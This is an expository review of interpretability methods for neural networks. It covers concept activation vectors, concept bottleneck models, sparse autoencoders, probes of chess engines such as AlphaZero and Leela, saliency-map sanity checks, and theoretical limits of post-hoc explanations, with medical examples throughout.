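The first medical test of TCAV was on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, Kim and colleagues found high scores for the signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also had a fairly high score. This may be why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

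She had no way to do that, because a developer would have to change the network. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a change based on the TCAV result would reduce the errors. A doctor using the network could at most learn to double-check its grade 2 results, since a TCAV score describes a class of photographs rather than an individual patient.

Aneurysms are either present or absent, but many medical signs are matters of degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, adapted the method to measurements such as the size of a cell nucleus. They replaced the classifier with a linear regression, which finds the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. They also replaced the count of positive derivatives with a score that reflects their size:

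$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

$R^2$ measures how well the regression fits, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the directional derivatives. The score is close to zero if the layer does not encode the measurement, or if the measurement raises some predictions and lowers others. The researchers rescale the scores so that the strongest concept gets 1 or −1.

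Their network distinguished tumour from normal tissue in breast cancer patients' lymph nodes with an accuracy of about 92%. The concepts came from a pathologists' grading system whose criteria include the size, shape and texture of nuclei. Higher contrast within the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour" (TCAV 0.75, $Br$ 0.25). Higher correlation, another measure of texture, pushed it strongly towards "normal" (TCAV 0.1, $Br$ −1). The contrast result agrees with the grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality. One measure of shape had an unstable direction that was probably random, yet its TCAV score was borderline significant ($p = 0.01$), while its $Br$ score was not significant ($p = 1.0$).

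A pathologist might be reassured that the network responds to recognised signs, but would have no reason to read any particular slide differently. Graziani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and did not test the explanations on pathologists.

Concept directions also work on inputs other than images, such as chess positions (in the engine AlphaZero) and hospital records. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours. Each patient's record had 70,770 possible features. The researchers ranked them with two attribution methods, and the two top-15 lists had little in common except blood urea and creatinine. Both measure kidney function, so they indicate that the kidneys are failing but not why, and give a doctor nothing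 to act on.

A concept could be more useful. The researchers defined one by the use of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), common painkillers that can damage the kidneys and that a doctor could stop. They compared patients who had received the drugs with patients who had not, matched on age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics. Both groups had developed kidney injury. The NSAID concept had only a small and unclear effect on the predictions. A concept based on antibiotics, a rough sign of infection, influenced the predictions, although the classifier for this concept was right only 61–65% of the time. The researchers found no significant direction for the patient's sex, but they warn that this does not prove the network did not use it.

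The survey *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) overstates the evidence on NSAIDs when it lists both NSAIDs and antibiotics as significant for these predictions. The classifier did better than chance, so the network's activations contained some information about NSAIDs, but the network may not have relied on it. The records also did not show whether the drugs had caused anyone's kidney injury. Mincu and colleagues left open whether such explanations can guide treatment or improve patients' outcomes.

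There is still little evidence from practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as only emerging in pathology research. However, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of clinicians' responses by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, links concept-based explanations to better results in several small studies.

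### How a concept direction can mislead

The choice of random examples can change the TCAV score. In the invented layer, suppose the doctor keeps the same network and microaneurysm photographs but draws the random photographs from another collection, where they average (5, 2). The direction becomes (0, 1), only photographs 1 and 3 have positive derivatives, and the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that the direction can depend strongly on these rather arbitrary examples, and note that earlier work had largely overlooked this. Nicolson and colleagues found the same dependence in practice when they re-examined a published use of concept vectors in melanoma diagnosis.

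The melanoma results were also impossible to interpret because the concepts were entangled, meaning that one direction stood for several concepts. Entanglement is easy to produce by accident. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits. Similarly, if the example photographs of a rare lesion mostly showed older patients, a high score for the lesion could partly reflect the network's response to age.

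A concept can get a high TCAV score even if the network ignores it. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an artificial dataset in which vertical lines were nearly always one colour and horizontal lines another. A network that had learned to classify the lines by orientation would still get a high score for colour. As a remedy, they describe creating the same picture in the other colour and checking whether the prediction changes. This is easy with coloured lines, but for an X-ray someone has to generate a realistic image in which only one finding differs.

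*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) attempts this for chest X-rays with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. The method identifies a direction in the compressed representation that corresponds to a finding such as an enlarged heart, moves an X-ray's compressed version along it, and reconstructs the result. Subtracting one image from the other shows what changed. But the direction comes from the autoencoder, and a separate diagnostic network may rely on something else, so its output for the altered image would also have to be checked.

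A concept may not correspond to a direction. Potassium in the blood, for example, can be dangerously high or dangerously low. If a layer encodes the level along a line, the abnormal cases are at both ends and the normal ones are in between, so no flat boundary separates them. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) mentions one response, which is to replace the direction with a region that can have a curved boundary. A concept's direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues built vectors that represented stripes on the left or on the right of a picture, though a user would probably have assumed that they represented stripes in general.

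The choice of layer also matters, because a direction in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in another. Nicolson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis in several layers and checking whether related concepts have related directions. The pathology review also suggests using examples from several hospitals or scanners and including concepts that should not matter. If an irrelevant concept gets a high score, the other scores are suspect. These checks catch many errors, but each requires someone to collect and label more examples.

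### Building the concepts into the model

With TCAV, the user has to work out afterwards whether the network relied on a concept. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by making its predictions from the concepts. One part of the model estimates from the image whether each concept on a fixed list is present. A second part, often a simple weighted sum, calculates the prediction from those estimates alone. The explanation is therefore part of the model rather than post-hoc.

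*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading knee arthritis from X-rays and on identifying bird species. Its models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and users could correct them. If a model missed a bone spur, for example, a radiologist could mark the spur as present and the model would recalculate the grade. Such corrections improved accuracy substantially. They also helped in a breast ultrasound study by Bunnell and colleagues, cited in *TRACE* (2026), in which clinicians corrected standard descriptions of lesions. Doctors can make these corrections during a consultation, an option that none of the three TCAV studies offered.

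The best evidence on whether people benefit comes from laypeople. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 participants either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The email concepts were fairly vague, such as time pressure, while the sparrow concepts were visible features, such as a striped chest. The model was right on 80% of the cases. Participants' average accuracy depended on what they saw:

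| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could correct | 83% | 83% |

The three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another in either study, so most of the benefit may have come from seeing the answer. About a third of the people who could correct the concepts never did. Leaving them out raised their group's sparrow figure to 86%, just significantly better than seeing the answer alone, but people who bother to make corrections may also be more careful in general. The same exclusion made no difference in the email study. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people actively use them. A radiologist reading a difficult scan might meet all three conditions, but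 neither study included radiologists.

The bottleneck also makes only the last step readable. The part that detects the concepts is usually a deep network, which can use shortcuts of its own. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which bottleneck models sometimes detected a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object. A model might report "bone spur" because of something else in the X-ray, and a radiologist who also saw a bone spur would have no reason to doubt it.

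A bottleneck model usually needs every concept marked as present or absent in every training image, which *TRACE* notes is expensive in specialised fields such as brain cancer. Labelling health records can be even more expensive, because someone has to read a patient's chart to decide whether a condition was present. Cheaper labels are often poor. In the standard bird dataset, labels apply to the whole species, so a bird photographed from behind may be labelled as having a striped breast. Bogani and colleagues had to choose their test images by hand to avoid this. Concept labels in medical datasets are also often noisy or incomplete, according to *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026).

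### Concepts found without labels

One way to avoid manual labelling is to have another AI model label the images. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to estimate how strongly each concept appears in each image, then learns concept vectors from those estimates. This takes much less human work, but any labelling mistake becomes part of the concept.

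The other approach is to extract the concepts from the network and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few active for any one image. Researchers hope each feature will then correspond to a single recognisable thing. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the technique to two image models using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. A language model that can read images described the 100 most coherent features of each image model. A second copy of the language model then had to pick the right description of each feature from five options. It succeeded for 70 features of one image model and 83 of the other, whereas guessing would get about 20 right.

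Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features per model recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance at recognising anatomy, measured by AUC. The original AUC was 0.907, so the ten features scored about 0.80. The percentage makes this result look better than it is, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would have recovered 55%. The features mostly described the type of scan, the viewing angle and the part of the body. The dataset contained no diseased tissue, so the study could not show whether the method finds the lesions that doctors care about. No medical expert has yet evaluated the descriptions.

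A larger study from November 2026 did include disease. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They found that 397 of the features were associated with a higher risk of at least one of 141 diseases one to four years later. Many matched known warning signs, such as cirrhosis for liver cancer, and most of the associations held at a second site. Nearly half of the predictive features from the scans did not consistently appear in the radiologists' reports.

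The study also shows why a correct explanation of a prediction may be a poor guide to treatment. Fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 later diseases, but 54 of those associations disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other findings and patient characteristics. The fluid was probably mostly a sign of underlying illness. If a model gave a patient a high risk score because of the fluid, an explanation citing it would be faithful to the model, but draining the fluid might do little to lower the risk.

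A concept's name can also make a model seem better understood than it is. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020) points out that a concept detector may not capture what the user means by the concept. A feature labelled "anxiety" might track prescriptions for sedatives, which doctors also give for other reasons. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a bottleneck to imitate an existing black box and names the concepts automatically. The paper warns that plausible names could create unwarranted trust, and recommends that people review them before anyone uses them in important decisions. A faithful copy may also reproduce any shortcut the black box relies on.

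Experts can also choose among several candidate sets of concepts. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a method that generates alternatives that all predict well, because the most predictive concepts may not match an expert's intuition. On health records, the method found four of the five concepts the researchers had defined in advance.

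Some features, though, fit no familiar concept. The feature with the most associations in *Glyph* came from the CT scans and was linked to 96 of the 141 diseases, and to 52 of them after adjustment. It often occurred in patients who had had their gallbladder removed, but neither that nor the liver conditions the researchers checked fully explained it. They call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning a pattern involving the liver and bile ducts that nobody has yet identified.

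## What have concept-based methods shown about chess engines?

Medical networks learn from labels that doctors supplied, so finding doctors' concepts inside them is not very surprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess engine, is a harder test because it learned entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. If its network contains something like "king safety", the concept cannot have come from human examples.

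Chess has other advantages. Over centuries, players have developed a large vocabulary for describing positions, and programmers have turned much of it into formulas. Software can therefore label 100,000 positions in a way that nobody could label X-rays. Anyone can also check a claim about a position by playing it out or consulting another engine.

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore continuations before the engine moves.

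### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network alone, without the search. For each concept they fitted a probe, a close relative of the concept activation vector. It is a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts the concept's value. If $z_n$ stands for the activations in position $n$ and $c_n$ for the concept's true value there, the probe for a numerical concept minimises

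$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term pushes most of the weights $w$ to zero, so the probe can use only a few of the layer's 16,384 activations. This limits its ability to compute the concept itself. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in a training run of a million steps. The concepts were parts of the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, another strong engine, and 116 more that the researchers programmed.

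Many of the probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so the information they found later came from training. Scores often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. Across the network's layers, they levelled off after about the tenth. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) give more detail in a longer preprint of the same title. From 64,000 steps, a probe at layer ten explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A threat of checkmate on the next move became easier to read all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Stockfish's measure of threats peaked in an early layer and then faded. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were never easy to read. The bishop pair (having both bishops) was clearest in the middle to late layers and only late in training, according to a summary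 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concepts. When they used only piece counts, the relative weights had approached the textbook values that beginners learn by about 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material (the total value of the pieces) mattered early, while king safety and mobility became important only from 32,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached a similar view before he saw these results. He examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material. He attributed the next improvement mainly to king safety.

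However, AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves during training, while human players widened theirs over time. Entropy, a measure of variety, is 4.32 bits if all 20 legal first moves are equally likely. AlphaZero started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. Human play rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded before 1800, when nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose, because the database has only 135 games from before 1800 and AlphaZero's training deliberately added random variation. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favoured a different reply, which experts consider equally good. An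 explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another trained in the same way.

The main limit of the probes is that they can detect concepts that the network doesn't use. In the study, probes could detect "imbalance", Stockfish's adjustment for unequal combinations of pieces, in early layers but not in the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. As with medical images, a probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the concept, and even in chess it can be impossible to change the concept alone. For instance, moving a threatened queen that shields its king also puts the king in check. Probes also find only the concepts that people think to look for. When the researchers split the activations into patterns without labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

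### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether the unexplained part contained ideas that people could learn. Nobody has labelled examples of an unknown concept, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search settles on one continuation and rejects others. If a concept is the reason, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line. The software therefore looks for a vector $v$ such that

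$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ steps of the chosen and the rejected line. It favours vectors with few non-zero weights. Suppose an invented layer has two units, with activations of (2, 1) and then (4, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 3) and then (2, 2) along the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) passes, because 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2, while (0, 1) fails at the first step. Many vectors pass when there is only one rejected line, so the researchers used several that branched off at different points. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

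This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to another network. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. These student networks improved more when trained on a concept's positions than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

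The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's vector from patterns in the network's activations, using either AlphaZero's games or human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A "novel" concept is therefore one whose vector fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, and a human player may already have had the idea.

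One of the resulting puzzles illustrates such a concept. The natural move for White is to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen and come out ahead, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who worked on this puzzle moved the bishop straight to e3, and called the detour "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

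The four grandmasters who took part were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each received four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, but was not told what the concepts were. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

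| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

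Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If studying the examples had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for eight rises and two falls, in whole puzzles, with a net gain of 11, so the evidence for a real gain is weaker than they report.

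The study also had no control group. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, or studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles in between. The second set may have been easier, since random allocation does not reliably balance the difficulty of so few puzzles. Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility that the examples encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Their experiment with student networks did include a control comparison.

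An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but chose another. The results suggest that elite players can learn to predict AlphaZero's moves better from a few examples. They are much weaker evidence that the players learned the specific concepts, and they do not show that anyone would win more games. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

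### Later work on other engines

Newer studies also find human concepts in chess networks, but give more reason to doubt that those concepts determine the move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search and is of the type used for language models. Their best probes recognised concepts such as control of the centre with around 80–85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. When they tested probes trained on ordinary chess on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, accuracy dropped by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe.

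Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers are "alien". The second conclusion is too strong because, as McGrath and colleagues had already pointed out, a linear probe cannot distinguish a concept that the later layers have discarded from one that they encode in a more complicated way.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, provides the best evidence that a network can contain the right answer without outputting it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activations into the part of the network that selects moves, to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and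 in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its representation of the winning continuation remained intact and still affected the output. The network's prediction of the result also favoured the winning move in 97.0% of the puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers gave too much weight to safe play. When they altered the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because they changed the suspected cause and saw the network's moves change. The result applies to the network without its search, and the search might have found many of the solutions.

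Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar diagnosis for one position in another version of Leela. White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different check 35.8%. The researchers split the network's computations into thousands of simpler features. By switching features off, they traced the mate's low probability to the network giving too much weight to what one pawn was defending.

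They also checked the names they had given some features against the rules of chess. The "opposing knight" feature was active on opposing knights and nowhere else. Another feature was supposed to detect squares from which the opposing queen threatened checkmate. It was right 67% of the time when active, but it detected only 10% of such threats. If a "tumour" feature in a medical model had the same detection rate, a doctor who saw only the label would not know that it missed nine tumours in ten.

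### What carries over to medicine

The warning about unused concepts applies directly to medicine, since the kidney network may not have used the information about painkillers in its activations. Explanations are much harder to check in medicine than in chess.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how thoroughly explanations of chess moves can be checked automatically. They asked eight language models to explain why Stockfish preferred one move to another by writing rules that were true after the better move and false after the worse one. They then tested each rule on three groups of new positions, 24 in total. Eight of these positions came from lines that began with the better move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. The rule "Black has a pawn on d6" fitted the original examples but was also true in one of these eight positions,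 so it could not explain the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. The models' average scores ranged from 3% to 17%, and from 17% to 30% when they chose from rules already tested on 200,000 positions.

Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for this test, because fifteen titled players preferred the higher-scoring explanation only 61% of the time, although this rose to 78% on questions where they all agreed. The test also has a limit that matters for medicine. Press and Golubev note that it measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used it.

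A hospital can't create eight near-copies of a patient, differing in only one finding, and see what happens to them. The unidentified liver and bile-duct pattern that researchers found in CT scans is perhaps the closest medical equivalent of a new AlphaZero concept. A grandmaster can check a queen sacrifice by working through a dozen moves, but doctors would have to follow new patients for years to check the CT pattern, and they might still not know whether it causes disease or only accompanies it.

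Some medical predictions can be checked quickly. A biopsy can settle whether a lesion is cancer, and a forecast of kidney injury within 48 hours can be checked once that time has passed. But treatment can make it unclear whether the prediction was right. If a doctor stops a drug after a warning and the kidneys stay healthy, the warning may have been false, or it may have prevented the injury.

Schut and colleagues hope that doctors could one day learn from a system that diagnoses cancer better than they do. Copying the chess study in medicine would be risky, because it counted agreement with AlphaZero as success. That measure is reasonable for an engine that has proved its strength in games, but by the same measure, a doctor who learned to match the pneumonia network by looking for the word PORTABLE on X-rays would appear to improve. A medical version would need confirmed diagnoses as the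 correct answers, patients from hospitals outside the model's training data, and a control group of doctors who spent the same time studying ordinary cases.

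## Do post-hoc explanations describe what the model actually does?

Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs. If an explanation matched the model for every input, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who can't tell whether an explanation is right have no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model.

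The argument fits global explanations best, such as a small decision tree trained to copy a lender's black box. Suppose the tree and the black box agree on 90% of applicants. The lender can run both on every application and withhold the tree's explanation when they disagree. The more serious problem is with the 90% where they agree, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could copy the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant might then hear that the model predicts an arrest because the defendant is Black, although the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it approximated the COMPAS risk score with a linear model that included race, and would rather call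 such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that every useful summary leaves things out. Rudin's argument shows that a simple explanation is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. A gradient omits nearly everything about a model but can give the exact slope at one point. Scientists also simplify on purpose. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, and engineers use it because they know it works at ordinary pressures and fails when a gas is close to condensing. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) cites philosophers of science who hold that accuracy alone does not determine the value of such an idealisation.

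A simplified explanation is defensible when users know roughly where it differs from the model, or can find out. A developer looking for faults can treat an explanation as a hint and then test the model. A refused applicant needs the reason for one decision and usually can't run the model to check. Anchors at least specify the cases to which they apply, unlike SHAP values.

Oh and Jin identify another limit, which would remain even if explanations were more faithful. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither shows that the model's calculations match the process that produces the outcome, such as the development of a disease. A faithful explanation of an accurate medical model can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, but researchers need other evidence to support it.

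### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do this, using several networks, including one that recognises objects in photographs. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, until the network had lost everything it had learned. They redrew the maps at each stage.

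Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same as the researchers randomised the layers. So did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to add detail. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed, as they should. With integrated gradients, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the map for a photograph of it after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they included the sign of each attribution, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

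In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on those images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also mistake the integrated gradients of such a network for a legitimate explanation.

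Saliency maps look convincing mainly because they trace edges. An edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network, produces very similar pictures. Rudin describes a photograph for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for a wrong label can look the same.

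Later work made it less certain which methods pass the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how the weights are randomised and how the similarity of two maps is measured. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that it also depends on the images. The experiments used pictures containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It may have failed the original test partly because a photograph of a single bird contains little besides the bird to highlight.

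Grad-CAM, the most common method in radiology, passed the original test. This is reassuring, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A map that changed meaninglessly with every new set of weights would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* points out that nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six post-hoc methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. They had no correct answer to compare the explanations with and no principled way to resolve the conflicts.

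Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the refused loan applicant described earlier, Shapley values ranked income first and the counterfactual did not include it, but both were correct answers to different questions. Someone who receives only one explanation may not know which question it answers. Choosing the method also gives the provider some control over what people see, and a provider with something to hide can manipulate explanations more directly.

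*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, with developers choosing how much disagreement to accept. Methods that agree can still misdescribe the model, since they can share an error. But gradients and LIME agree perfectly on a linear model, so training for agreement may push a model towards simpler behaviour near each case, which would make the explanations more reliable by changing the model.

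### What a reader can rule out

Two sets of theorems help explain why the experiments turned out badly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. It proves that, for classes of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses these attributions to infer how a model responds to a feature is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

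If a model with one input predicts a risk of 10% at the baseline and 30% for the patient, the input must get all 20 percentage points for the attributions to add up to the difference. This is true whether the risk at the patient's value is rising, flat or falling. A positive attribution therefore does not mean that increasing the input would increase the risk, and an attribution of zero does not mean that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. In experiments on eight standard datasets, they also found that the methods can do badly on average, not only in the worst case. To answer a specific question about a model, they recommend running it many times on altered inputs.

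Günther and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, cover more kinds of explanation. They treat an explanation as evidence and ask which possible models it lets a reader rule out. The reader starts with some background knowledge, represented by a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the model $f$. It might be the class of all decision trees. The prediction for a case $x_0$ narrows this down to the functions that give the same prediction:

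$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

The explanation narrows it down further, to the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ of functions that would also have received the same explanation. To see whether the reader has learned anything useful, draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases and list every pattern of predictions that each set of functions can produce on them. The explanation is informative if the second list is sometimes shorter:

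$$\Pr_{S}\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out a single pattern. If it fails to do so for samples of any size, the reader learns nothing from it about the model's predictions for other cases. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail, for example if it merely repeats the model's output.

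Gradients fail if the model could be any differentiable function, meaning any function with a slope at every point. Consider two invented models that predict a patient's risk, in per cent, from a laboratory reading $x$ between 3 and 6:

$$f(x) = 20 + 5(x - 4), \qquad g(x) = 20 + 0.005\,\sin\big(1000(x - 4)\big)$$

For a patient with a reading of 4, both predict a risk of 20%, and both have a slope of 5 points per unit (for $g$, this is 0.005 × 1000). A doctor who saw only the prediction and the slope could not tell the models apart, although they differ greatly for other patients:

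| Reading | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk according to $f$ | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk according to $g$ | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model $g$ is practically constant, with a ripple too small to see. The theorem generalises this trick. Any smooth curve that predicts 20% at a reading of 4 can be bent in a small region around 4 so that its slope at 4 is 5, whatever it predicts for a sample of other patients. If the region is narrow enough, none of those patients falls within it, so their predictions stay the same. Knowing the slope at 4 therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions for them.

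Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other main methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any differentiable function or any decision tree | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | (neither of these) | the model is any differentiable function or any tree |
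| SHAP (interventional) | any decision tree | the model is a tree of limited depth |
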